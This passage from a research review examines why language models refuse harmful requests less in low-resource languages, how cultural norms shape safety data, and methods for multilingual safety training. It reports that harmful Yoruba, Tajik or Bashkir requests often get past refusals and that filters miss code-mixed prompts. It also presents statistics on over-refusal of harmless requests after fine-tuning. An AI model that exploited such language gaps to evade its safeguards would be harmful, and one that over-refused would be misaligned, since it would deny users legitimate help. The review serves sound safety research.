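| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 | 74.0% | 0.288 | 56.6% | 0.230 |

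English has the best separation between harmful and harmless requests in every model, but the other languages fit the explanation badly. In Llama, Yoruba is better separated than German, yet the model answered 82.9% of the harmful Yoruba requests and 3.5% of the German ones. Qwen shows the same reversal, and Yoruba comes last only in Gemma. Wang and colleagues reply that harmful Yoruba requests form a compact cluster, which raises the score even though the cluster lies close to the harmless one. That may be right, but then the score can't be used to rank languages by risk. Their account is better supported by the finding that the harmful requests the models answered lay between the refused ones and the harmless ones.

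### Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language of the 14, so in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. The table uses Joshi and colleagues' classes, where class 5 languages have the most resources.

| Language | Class | Harmful requests answered | Separation |
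|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |

Here separation and refusal decrease together, except in the last two languages, whose scores are close. For four of the languages, Ivanova calculated 95% confidence intervals by resampling the requests. The interval for Belarusian (0.155 to 0.195) is far from those for English and Tajik, so the gradient isn't due to the choice of test requests.

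The Belarusian direction closely matched the English one, while the Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir directions diverged from it. At layer 30, which Ivanova used for English, the Bashkir direction had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with the English one, meaning they were almost perpendicular. The match with English was better at around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. The model seems to have some refusal signal in these languages, but at layers where refusals learned in English may not use it. The Bashkir and Tajik directions were also too weak or noisy to have much effect in other languages. Ivanova concludes that the sharing between languages is a matter of degree, holding among those in which the model already refuses fairly reliably and breaking down in those where it hardly refuses at all.

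The rates probably overstate the danger, because the classifier counted any reply that was not a refusal, which would include garbled ones. In Belarusian, the share of actually harmful answers was about 16%, not 24.7%. Ivanova tested one model with machine-translated requests and used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the translations. This check works better for Belarusian and Tajik, which are closely related to Russian and Farsi, than for Bashkir.

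### Four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and also rewrote the requests around local life, so that each had a literal and a localised version. The researchers then calculated the retained component at layer 16 of several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the table, the figure for literal translations comes before the one for localised requests.

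| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

A negative figure means that harmful requests lie slightly further back along the English direction than harmless ones. Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. Native speakers who read the models' answers also found Llama's refusals comparatively good in Swahili, so the exception seems to reflect real behaviour.

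Localising the requests made little difference. The directions for literal and localised requests were almost identical (cosine similarity between 0.95 and 0.996), and both retained similar amounts of the English direction. The shared signal was therefore missing even from requests without unfamiliar cultural content. Poor comprehension was not always the cause either, since Mistral complied with one harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. In Amharic, however, fragmented tokens and corrupted script may have distorted the internal states before the model could assess harm, and Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect their measurements.

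The estimated probability that the models would begin with a standard refusal phrase averaged about 1% for both literal and localised requests. This confirms that refusals were rare, but the estimate misses refusals that are worded differently or written in the wrong language, and these models often answer in the wrong language.

### Why the studies disagree

Wang and colleagues found a universal direction and Oppong and colleagues found hardly any overlap, but they studied different languages. Nearly all the languages in the first study have plenty of text, while English was the only well-resourced language in the second. Ivanova found both patterns within one model, where Belarusian behaves much like the languages in the first study, and Tajik and Bashkir behave more like those in the second.

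Differences between models explain part of the rest. Swahili retains 27.3% of the English direction in Llama and −7.4% in Mistral, which are similar in size. Size also has some influence. On the same test set, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered 9.6% of the harmful requests in English and 74.0% in Yoruba, while the 14-billion-parameter version answered 4.9% and 61.5%. The larger version is safer in both languages, but its rates in the two languages still differ by more than 50 points. Size can't explain the conflict between the first and third studies, though, because Wang and colleagues took their detailed measurements on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, nearly the same size as Oppong and colleagues' models. How the largest commercial models recognise harmful requests in different languages is unknown.

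The retained component depends on length as well as direction, because it is the cosine similarity multiplied by the ratio of the arrow's length to that of the English arrow. Dividing the published figures shows that the arrows in the four African languages are only about 30% to 60% as long as the English one, so they would retain only that much even if they were parallel to it. The angle accounts for the rest of the loss.

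*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. The model's harm directions in Indian languages were closely aligned with the English one, with a cosine similarity of 0.90, but they were 22 to 25 units long, compared with 37.4 for English. If these directions are differences of averages, like the refusal direction, the signal along the English direction would be 53% to 60% as strong in the Indian languages as in English. The same model could therefore be cited as evidence that languages share a harm direction or that the signal is nearly halved outside English.

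Two choices in the procedure also contribute to the different results. Before calculating the directions, Wang and colleagues removed harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. In Yoruba, this leaves only the minority of requests for which refusal works, which probably makes the direction look more like the English one. They also searched for the layer that best captured refusal in each model, whereas Oppong and colleagues' main figures come from layer 16 in every model. Ivanova's Bashkir result shows that a single layer can miss a signal that appears in other layers. These differences don't explain every disagreement. Wang and colleagues describe the Yoruba direction as roughly parallel to the English one in Qwen2.5 7B, while Ivanova finds that it diverges substantially in the 14B version.

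### Recognising harm without refusing

A model could answer a harmful request in Swahili because it did not recognise the harm, or because it recognised the harm but still did not refuse. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tried to distinguish these two causes. They extended Wang and colleagues' test set to 23 languages and used the same three models. They classed languages that made up more than 1% of Common Crawl as high-resource, and those that made up less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) as low-resource.

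The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the medium-resource group and 43.9% in the low-resource group. Between the high- and low-resource groups, Llama's refusal rate fell from 83.5% to 32.5%, while Gemma's fell only from 94.5% to 70.3%. The models refused just 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so the problem is specific to harmful ones. GPT-4o mini judged which answers were refusals, and it agreed with human judgements on 92.5% of 600 answers. It mislabelled other answers as refusals more often than it missed refusals, so the true refusal rates may be lower.

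Aziz and colleagues then calculated a single refusal direction, which they call the harmfulness direction, from the ten high-resource languages together. They scored each request by how far the model's internal state lay along this direction. To test the scores, they measured the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 if the scores are no better than chance and 1 if they separate the requests perfectly. It was above 0.85 for most of the 23 languages and far above 0.5 even for the weakest low-resource ones. In several cases the scores separated the requests well although the model seldom refused.

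This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' low silhouette scores. A silhouette score compares distances across every dimension, most of which have nothing to do with harm, whereas Aziz and colleagues compared the groups along a single line. Two groups can be poorly separated by overall distance and still be easy to tell apart along that line.

In low-resource languages, however, the scores of harmful requests fell below the range associated with refusal. Suppose harmful English requests score around 8, harmless ones around 2, and the model tends to refuse above 5. If harmful Swahili requests score around 4 and harmless ones around 0, the scores still separate the two kinds of request well, but the model answers nearly all of them. Aziz and colleagues accept that this shift does not explain every failure to refuse, since the separation is weak in some languages and models.

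*Decided Upstream, Written Late* describes a mixture-of-experts model in which detecting harm and producing a refusal also seem to be separate steps. The model's signal for harm is weak and appears in the middle layers. The change in internal state that accompanies a refusal grows mainly in the later layers and is nearly orthogonal to the harm signal, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. Such a model could detect harm about equally well in several languages and still refuse much less often in some of them. This is consistent with the finding by Zhang, Yu and colleagues that Qwen sometimes reasons safely and then gives a harmful answer, far more often in Nepali than in English.

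Oppong and colleagues report that harmful Amharic requests have a negative retained component in Llama and Qwen2.5, which means they score lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. The scores should then separate harmful from harmless requests no better than guessing, yet Aziz and colleagues found that they did far better than guessing in every low-resource language, including Amharic. For Qwen, the two teams measured at nearly the same layer, 15 and 16, so the choice of layer probably doesn't explain the conflict. It could come from the directions, since one team pooled ten languages and the other used only English, or from the requests. Aziz and colleagues drew the harmful and harmless requests from separate English collections, so their scores may partly reflect differences in topic or phrasing rather than harm. If so, they overstate how well the models recognise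 harm in Amharic. Running both calculations on Oppong and colleagues' native-speaker-corrected requests would show which explanation is right.

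## Whose idea of harm the safety data record

Even a model that refused as reliably in Swahili as in English would still learn what counts as harm from its safety data. People shape that definition at several points, from the first list of forbidden topics to the wording of the refusals, and most of them do so before translation begins.

### Where norms enter

A harm taxonomy is the list of categories that a dataset counts as harmful, and it determines what prompt writers write about and what raters look for. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) describes the Aya red-teaming data, for which paid native speakers of eight languages wrote harmful prompts that fitted such a list. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.) Most of the categories, such as self-harm and incitement to violence, would appear on almost anyone's list.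 But the definition of profanity includes blasphemous language, which some countries punish and others protect.

Taxonomies also reflect assumptions about the law. The instructions to the Aya prompt writers give a question about using marijuana as an example of a local harm, because many countries allow the drug. Without that instruction, a taxonomy written in a country that bans marijuana could easily classify the question as harmful everywhere.

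The people who write the prompts decide which examples of each category a model will see. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) estimated that 57% of participants in Adversarial Nibbler, an online challenge to make image generators produce harmful pictures, were from North America. Much of the challenge's data did not overlap with the prompts the researchers had collected in Ghana, Nigeria and India, and most of this non-overlapping data came from a single participant.

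Raters then judge the material, usually by choosing from fixed labels. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people whether AI-generated images were biased, sexually explicit or violent, and let them add comments. Many of the 5,372 comments gave reasons that the three labels didn't cover. Some raters found a distorted face frightening, and others objected to the request behind a harmless picture. An automatic classifier found moral language in 24.4% of the comments but none in the raters' instructions.

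Developers often replace raters with an LLM judge that follows written principles. The norms then come from whoever wrote the principles and from the judge's own training. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, tested whether a model can judge as members of a culture would when given only a written description of that culture. They gave Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano definitions of four sets of cultural values and asked how a person holding each set would rate a text. They also trained two smaller open models on human ratings. Only one dataset had ratings from all four cultural groups. On that dataset, for two of the groups, none of the models clearly beat a rule that calls every text unsafe.

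Safety training also sets the tone of a refusal, because the model learns to imitate or favour particular answers. A refusal can include an apology, a reference to the law, a lecture or a suggested alternative, and a manner that seems polite in one country may seem cold or condescending in another. In the Aya experiments, two Cohere models wrote all the answers to the harmful prompts, and GPT-4 picked the better one of each pair. Native speakers supplied the original prompts but did not help decide what a good refusal sounds like.

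### Who the raters were

Saakyan and colleagues write that most datasets for training on human feedback rely on geographically homogeneous raters, and cite 2022 work from Anthropic and DeepMind as examples. The exception they name is PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people held conversations with chatbots and rated them. The 1,303 PRISM raters in their analysis were born in 69 countries, but 68.5% were white.

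One review examined how often researchers record where raters come from by searching major conferences for papers on culture, datasets and safety, and following citations from well-known datasets. Of 1,062 candidates, only eight recorded both the raters' demographics, such as age and gender, and a geographic sign of their cultural background, such as country of birth. That is under 1% of the candidates, but the share of safety datasets with such records could be higher, because the keyword search probably also returned many papers that collected no ratings.

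Two of the eight datasets, DIVE and CulturalFrames, contain ratings of AI-generated images. PRISM and DICES-990 cover conversations with chatbots, and NLPositionality, D3, CREHate and Severity cover written text or topics. None of the eight balanced its raters by all four of culture, age, gender and ethnicity. In NLPositionality, 97% of the raters belonged to one cultural group.

### Does culture change the ratings?

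Saakyan and colleagues asked whether culture matters once age, gender and ethnicity are taken into account. They defined culture using a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, authority and politics. The map places each country on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. The two scales account for more than 70% of the differences between countries in the survey's answers.

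Countries with similar values and a shared history form a cultural zone, such as the Confucian or the English-speaking one. Countries in the same zone don't have to be near each other. The Philippines, for example, is in the Latin American zone.

The researchers then fitted a regression, which estimates how much each of several influences contributes to a rating:

rating = b₀ + b_D·D + b_C·C + u + v + e

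Here b₀ is the average rating, D stands for the rater's age, gender and ethnicity, and C for the rater's cultural zone. The term u is the rater's personal strictness, v is how bad the item is, and e is whatever remains. Suppose the average is 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4. An item that is worse than average adds 1.0, a strict rater adds 0.4, and a zone whose members are slightly lenient takes off 0.3. Leaving demographics aside, the formula predicts a rating of 2.6. (For yes-or-no ratings, the researchers used a version that predicts the probability of "unsafe".)

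They fitted the formula with and without the cultural term and tested whether the term improved the fit by more than chance would. It did in six of the eight datasets, so in those six a rater's cultural zone helped predict the rating even after accounting for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity.

The variance of u measures how much raters differ in personal strictness, and the size of the effect is how much that variance falls when culture is added. If it falls from 1.00 to 0.95, culture explains 5% of the differences between raters. The table gives this reduction for each dataset, along with the share of items that only one cultural group found unsafe.

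| Dataset | Raters | Where the raters came from | Rater differences explained by culture, after demographics | Items that only one group found unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 636 | UK and US residents born in 50 countries | None | 13.9% |
| CulturalFrames | 379 | Born in 10 countries | 18.5% | Not measurable |
| PRISM | 1,303 | Born in 69 countries | 1.1% | Not measurable |
| DICES-990 | 119 | US and India | 6.5% | 13.1% |
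| NLPositionality | 505 | 16 countries | 2.1% (not significant) | 11.1% (1 of 9 items) |
| D3 | 4,309 | 21 countries | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| CREHate | 1,039 | Australia, UK, US, Singapore, South Africa | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| Severity | 1,416 | 8 countries | 3.2% | 3.0% |

On average, culture explained 4.6% of the differences between raters after accounting for demographics, and 5.1% on its own. Demographics alone explained 5.3%. Two people from the same cultural zone therefore differ in strictness almost as much as two people from different zones.

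Even this modest average depends heavily on CulturalFrames, without which the figure after accounting for demographics falls to 2.7%. In CulturalFrames, raters from each culture judged their own set of images, so the formula can't fully distinguish stricter raters from worse images. In DIVE, by contrast, culture predicted ratings when tested alone but added nothing after demographics, perhaps because all the raters lived in the UK or the US and their ethnicity already indicated much about where they were born.

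The regression may also understate the effect of culture, because it measures only whether people from one zone are stricter overall. If raters in one zone objected more to insults against religion and less to swearing, the two differences could cancel out, and the regression would show no effect of culture even though the groups disagreed about many items.

### Content that only one group finds unsafe

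Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants, such as traditional countries with survival values, and looked for items that only one quadrant would consider unsafe. They counted a quadrant only if at least three of its raters had judged the item and those raters were not all of the same gender or age group. In DIVE and Severity, two of the six datasets that allowed this comparison, the raters also had to include more than one ethnicity.

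If k of a quadrant's n raters call an item unsafe, the method estimates the probability H that a majority of people in that quadrant would agree. Few raters give an uncertain estimate, so three out of three gives 94% instead of certainty. The score for a quadrant is then

S = H × (1 − H′) × (1 − H″) …

where H′, H″ and so on are the same probabilities for the other quadrants. The score is high when one quadrant objects and the rest do not. An item counts as culturally sensitive if S exceeds 0.5. In D3, for example, all five raters from traditional countries with self-expression values objected to an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church, and none of the eight from secular countries with self-expression values did. With these two groups alone, S is 0.98.

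In most of the datasets, about 10% of items crossed the threshold. Without raters from the objecting quadrant, the other raters would probably have judged these items safe. The paper's conclusion describes this as about 10% of unsafe items being missed, but the figure is a percentage of all items that at least two quadrants rated, including safe ones.

The figure also depends on the threshold. If three out of three raters object in one quadrant and one out of three in another, S is 0.64, so six raters are enough to classify an item as culturally sensitive. The share falls to 3.4% at a threshold of 0.7 and to 0.4% at 0.9. For most of the rating scales, the researchers also counted any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe, which probably increased the number of objections.

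Of the 915 sensitive items across the datasets, 484 (53%) were judged unsafe only by raters from traditional countries with survival values, a group that includes India. Another 209 (23%) were judged unsafe only by raters from secular countries with self-expression values. One of these was a comment congratulating Uganda on its fight against homosexuality, which 11 of 15 raters in that group found hateful, compared with one of five raters from secular countries with survival values.

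### Global and local harms in the Aya data

Aakanksha and colleagues asked people writing prompts in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to mark each one as harmful everywhere (global) or only in particular cultures or languages (local). Of the 7,419 prompts, 2,529 (34%) were local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. This variation probably reflects the prompt writers' interpretations as much as the cultures, since the instructions include a complaint that many people had answered the global-or-local question incorrectly.

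The local label covers two kinds of prompt. Some are harmful by almost any standard, but a reader needs local knowledge to see it. A Filipino example attacks the Badjao, an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has neglected, and a Hindi one concerns threats against Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system. Countries disagree about whether other prompts, such as the marijuana question, are harmful. A model needs more information to recognise the harm in the first kind, but for the second, somebody has to decide which country's rule applies.

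The researchers took 50 global and 50 local prompts in each of six languages and had a Cohere model write variations on them. They then trained three copies of the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23, a multilingual model, first on good answers and then with direct preference optimisation. About 15% of the training examples concerned safety, and these covered global harms only, local harms only, or both, depending on the copy. The table shows the share of harmful answers to the human-written prompts. The rates before training were calculated from the published reductions.

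| Safety examples | Prompts with local harms | Prompts with global harms |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 26% | About 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on global harms more than halved harmful answers to prompts about local ones, so the model learned much that was general. Training on local harms reduced harmful answers even more, for both global and local prompts. Local harms may be subtler and teach a model to look beyond alarming words. The results only partly support this explanation, because a copy trained on both kinds of examples did no better than one trained only on global examples.

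GPT-4 graded these answers and had also chosen the preferred answers for training, so the experiment partly measures how well the model learned GPT-4's standards. Native speakers who checked a sample judged 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 judged 30.8% harmful. For the copy trained on both kinds of harm, the figures were 30.5% and 14.4%. Both sets of ratings show a large improvement, but native speakers found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did.

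French was the exception. Harmful answers fell by 32.1% overall, the smallest reduction of the six languages, while harmful answers to the local prompts increased. One of the published French local prompts is a request for ideas on how to expose the incompetence of the French police and cut their budget. In a democracy that is ordinary political speech, and helping with it would not be wrong. If many of the French local prompts are like this one, part of the increase may not be harm. The study also did not test whether training made the models refuse harmless requests about local subjects; its general tests used prompts chosen to be free of cultural content.

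### Where a general rule and local people disagree

For the PLACES dataset, Rastogi and colleagues worked with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India. Students typed prompts into an interface that showed 12 images from several AI image generators. They marked the harmful ones and explained why. Over 12 weeks they submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and images. In about 15% of these, they wrote their own reason because the fixed options for the type of harm or the method used did not fit.

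These comments showed a mismatch between the usual categories of harm and what a community considers wrong, which the researchers call normative dissonance. Students in India objected to images of people wearing sandals in a temple, using the national flag as a blanket or keeping peacocks as pets, which is against Indian law. In Ghana they objected to Ga fishermen fishing on a Tuesday, which is taboo, and to a man waving with his left hand. A broken mirror and a monitor lizard in a house were bad omens.

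A ban on violence, hate and sexual content would permit all of these images. Some are mistakes that a developer could fix without making the model refuse any prompts. One student asked for Indian children greeting their elders respectfully, and the model showed a child shaking hands instead of touching the elder's feet. A prompt about a surgeon from the Ewe people of Ghana produced a white man operating on a sheep. The prompts for the fishermen and the peacocks, however, asked for what the student found objectionable. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond in such cases.

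Local contributors can also be wrong about a norm. One student reported that an image of someone chewing gum in Singapore showed an illegal act, but the law there restricts importing and selling gum, not chewing it. All the contributors were students, so they were probably younger, better educated and more familiar with Western media than their neighbours. The workshops and materials were in English.

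Safety filters miss harmful prompts and flag harmless ones in the language that people in these places use, which often mixes English with local words. Rastogi and colleagues ran two filters on the mixed-language prompts and on fully English versions. ShieldGemma, a Google model, missed 39% of the mixed-language prompts whose English versions it had flagged, and Perspective API, a toxicity scorer, missed about 25%. Perspective also flagged about 6% of the prompts whose English versions it had passed, and ShieldGemma flagged about 2%. One harmless prompt asked for a picture of a man holding a rope, and a filter flagged it only when the word for "rope" was in Hausa. These comparisons treat the English verdict as correct, although a filter can be wrong in English too.

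A majority of raters can also suppress harmless speech by the people a rule is meant to protect. In the study by Wang and colleagues, one prompt contained a racial slur against Black people. Every non-Black rater called the resulting image unsafe and every Black rater called it safe, so a majority vote would have labelled it unsafe. The raters were balanced by ethnicity, gender and age, but not by country. Their numbers match those of DIVE so closely that they are probably the same people, in which case only about six Black raters saw the image.

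### One list of harms or many

Developers could apply one list of harms everywhere, follow local norms throughout, or keep a common core and add to it locally.

The Aya results support using a single list of harms, since two-thirds of the prompts described harms their writers considered universal, and training on these also reduced local harms. One list is easier to test, and users can't avoid it by claiming to be in another country. But someone in a particular country has to write it, and people who agree on the list may still disagree about what falls under it. For example, most of the raters who disagreed about the comment on Uganda would presumably agree that hate speech is harmful.

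Following local norms throughout would respect such differences, but it is hard to say whose norms are the local ones. Culture explains only about 5% of the differences in strictness between raters, so no small group can speak for a country. Languages don't mark the boundaries either, since Spanish and Arabic are each spoken in about twenty countries with different laws. Local majorities can also be hostile to local minorities. The comment about Uganda would be acceptable wherever most people shared its view, and gay people there would have the most to fear from it. (None of the raters was a Ugandan national, and five people are too few to establish a group's view.)

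The third policy resembles the Aya team's division into global and local harms. Its main difficulty is that, like the local label, it combines harms that require local knowledge to understand with acts that only some places forbid.

A serious objection to using local norms is that they can bring repressive speech laws into safety data. Some countries punish insults to the head of state, criticism of the army or blasphemy, and raters who follow the law there could in good faith mark such speech as harmful. The Aya instructions covered only whether a prompt was harmful in some culture, not whether the culture's rule deserved to be followed. The French prompt about the police shows that political criticism can be recorded as a local harm even in a country that strongly protects speech. Developers already try to keep some political norms out of their data. The Olmo team, for instance, removed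 examples that reflected Chinese political values.

The objection applies only to local additions that create new prohibitions. Teaching a model to recognize that a Filipino prompt attacks the Badjao does not create one, because attacks on ethnic groups are already on the common list. Teaching it to refuse pictures of peacocks kept as pets, or criticism of the police, does. It would be reasonable to accept additions of knowledge freely but ask for a separate justification for each new prohibition, including evidence that the people it would disadvantage had a say.

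A model with local knowledge can recognize that a picture of pork in a mosque will offend, but not whether the picture is being used to harass Muslims or as satire.

Counting objections from every culture creates a similar risk. Saakyan and colleagues call an item a false negative if it passes as safe although one quadrant considers it unsafe. This definition makes sense for finding items that need more discussion, but as a rule for refusals it would give every culture a veto, and a common list would become more restrictive with each culture added. Models would refuse the comment about the Catholic Church for everyone, including secular readers, none of whom found it harmful.

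A single list doesn't avoid the problem, because the people who write it also bring their own country's rules. If their country bans marijuana, their list may lead models to refuse Canadians' questions about a product that is legal in Canada, based on a ban Canadians didn't vote for.

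## Methods that extend safety training to more languages

After deciding what a model should refuse, developers must still teach it to refuse those things in languages with few safety examples. They can create the missing examples, extend the model's existing English behaviour to other languages, edit the model directly, or screen its traffic with a guard classifier. Most of these methods greatly lower the harmful-response rate on translated tests. They differ more in their side effects, such as refusals of harmless requests and lost general ability.

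### Translating English safety data

The simplest method is to machine-translate English requests and their refusals, then fine-tune the model on the translations. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used this method as a baseline in *English as Defense Proxy*, training Llama 3 8B on 500 such examples in ten languages. The model's harmful-response rate on MultiJail fell from 10.9% to 1.05%.

The model also lost most of its general ability in other languages. On multiple-choice knowledge questions in five languages, its accuracy fell from 47.0% to 25.2%, about the same as guessing among four options. With ordinary instruction data added to the mix, accuracy fell to 10.1%. A DeepSeek model lost only 1.6 points from the same refusal training. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, also found that the damage depended heavily on the model when they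 fine-tuned models on safe answers produced with GPT-4o. Llama 3 8B fell from 48.2% to 17.7% on the knowledge test, while Qwen3 8B fell from 64.7% to 59.2%.

Translation quality matters more than quantity. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi experiment in which 40,000 translated preference examples, filtered for quality, worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Qin and colleagues put the cost of translating with GPT-4o at $650 for safe answers and $1,200 for the pairs of good and bad answers required for preference tuning.

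In languages a model knows reasonably well, the method can work without much damage, as it did in the twelve-language RefusEU training of the 70B Llama. It helps little where the translations are garbled, and it doesn't cover harms missing from the English data.

### Filling translated templates

Neuwinger and colleagues tried to add local content without hiring writers in every language. Their dataset, MSafeTemp, has a test set in 60 languages and a much larger training set in 44 languages.

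For training, Neuwinger and colleagues started with 2,500 harmful English prompts and set 500 aside for testing. A Gemma model replaced the few words that made each prompt harmful with labelled gaps. Models are less likely to refuse to translate such a template than a complete harmful request. Gemma translated the text around the gaps, wrote two paraphrases and filled the gaps in each version in five ways, giving up to 15 harmful prompts for each original prompt in each language. It also filled the gaps with harmless text. GPT-OSS-120B, a model from a different family, checked the results at each stage.

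The local names came from a "cultural card" for each language, which listed groups, organisations, events and charged concepts. Gemma wrote the cards, Gemini corrected them, and the researchers checked by hand only the cards for a few languages they knew. The judge found suitable local names for only 28% of the training templates, so localised prompts make up about 5% of the 1.84 million prompts in the training and test splits.

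An invented, harmless example in Swahili shows the steps.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| English request | Write a message inviting neighbours to help with the park clean-up. |
| Template | Write a message inviting GROUP to help with ACTIVITY. |
| Translated template | Andika ujumbe unaowaalika GROUP kusaidia katika ACTIVITY. |
| General filling | GROUP = *majirani* (neighbours), ACTIVITY = *usafi wa bustani* (cleaning the park) |
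| Local filling | GROUP = *wanachama wa chama* (members of a savings group), ACTIVITY = *harambee ya shule* (a community fundraiser for a school, common in Kenya) |
| Example for supervised fine-tuning | The Swahili request with a friendly invitation as the answer |
| Pair for preference tuning | The same request, with the invitation as the better answer and an unnecessary refusal as the worse one |

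When a filling is harmful, the good answer is a refusal and the worse one is a harmful answer that the model itself produced. Local fillings can also be ambiguous. In the example, *chama* can mean a political party as well as a savings group, which a reader who doesn't know Kenya might miss.

Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several small models on this material mixed with ordinary instructions, then trained them with DPO on pairs of their own answers. For Apertus, 91% of the pairs concerned harmless requests, so DPO mostly corrected over-refusal. The table gives averages over 60 languages for harmful responses and over-refusal. The general knowledge and mathematics scores are accuracy on standard tests.

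| Model | Harmful-response rate, before → after | Over-refusal: before → after fine-tuning → after DPO | General knowledge, before → after | Mathematics, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 61.6% → 61.7% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 70.2% → 64.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 67.1% → 62.3% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
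| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 72.0% → 63.6% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

Safety improved greatly for three of the four models, and nearly as much in the 16 languages absent from the training data. Apertus 8B's harmful-response rate on requests wrapped in known jailbreak prompts also fell from 31.8% to 0.2%.

All four models scored 7 to 16 points lower in mathematics. The researchers suspect that the causes were the quality of their ordinary instruction data and the aggressiveness of the fine-tuning. Olmo's over-refusal rose from under 3% to almost 20%. On a separate test of toxic text, fine-tuning raised Apertus 8B's score from 4.7 to 11.7, and DPO brought it back down to 5.8. Neplenbroek and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared the two training methods.

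The over-refusal figures may be too high. In 15 sets of ratings covering 11 languages, safety professionals who were native or fluent speakers supported 91% of the "harmful" labels they checked but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of the supposedly harmless prompts probably deserved a refusal. A second judge also classed most of the over-refusal that followed fine-tuning as hedged or partial answers, not outright refusals.

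The same raters gave the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. But most languages had a single rater, and the 11 languages rated were Chinese and ten European ones. Quality varied even among the European languages, with Greek scoring 3.4 for naturalness, and the scores don't show whether the Yoruba or Bengali prompts are good. The cultural cards for Yoruba and Bengali contain what Google's models learned about those cultures, and a model that needs safety training because it learned little about a place is a doubtful source of information about local harms.

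Local names seem to expose failures that general ones miss. Neuwinger and colleagues filled identical prompt frames in 12 languages with either general or local details. The two kinds broke two models about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours they drew out appeared with both. Of the failures that appeared with only one kind, about 45% came from the local details. The main training results combine all the data, so they can't show how much the local prompts contributed to the gains.

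### Teaching other languages from the model's own English behaviour

Templates still require a good answer to every request. Self-distillation avoids this by training a model to match its own predictions under a more helpful prompt. Qin and colleagues used only the questions from XSafety, in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The same model serves as both student and teacher. For a Bengali question, the student receives only the question, while the teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The student is then trained to match the teacher's next-token predictions.

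Let S(v) and T(v) be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v. The difference between them at one position in the answer is

D = Σ S(v) log[S(v) / T(v)]

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. In an invented example with only two possible opening tokens, the student gives 20% to one that begins a refusal and 80% to one that begins a helpful answer, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. D is then 0.2 log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.1), or 1.36. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, D falls to 0.04.

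Training minimises a weighted average of D over the answer's tokens. Each token's weight is the teacher's certainty (from 0 to 1) multiplied by 1 minus the student's probability for the teacher's most likely token. The weight starts at about 0.7 for the opening token above. It is below 0.05 for a later token to which both models give a probability of 95%, so training concentrates on the tokens that affect whether the model refuses. The weighting lowered Llama 3 8B's final harmful-response rate only from 3.3% to 2.0%, so most of the gain comes from learning from the teacher, with or without the weighting.

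On MultiJail, the rate for Llama 3 8B fell from 21.2% to 2.0% across ten languages. It also fell in two languages that were not used in training, from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese. The knowledge score stayed at 48.2%, and accuracy on multilingual mathematics rose from 56.0% to 58.1%. GPT-4o graded the answers, and two other judges produced consistent rankings of the methods.

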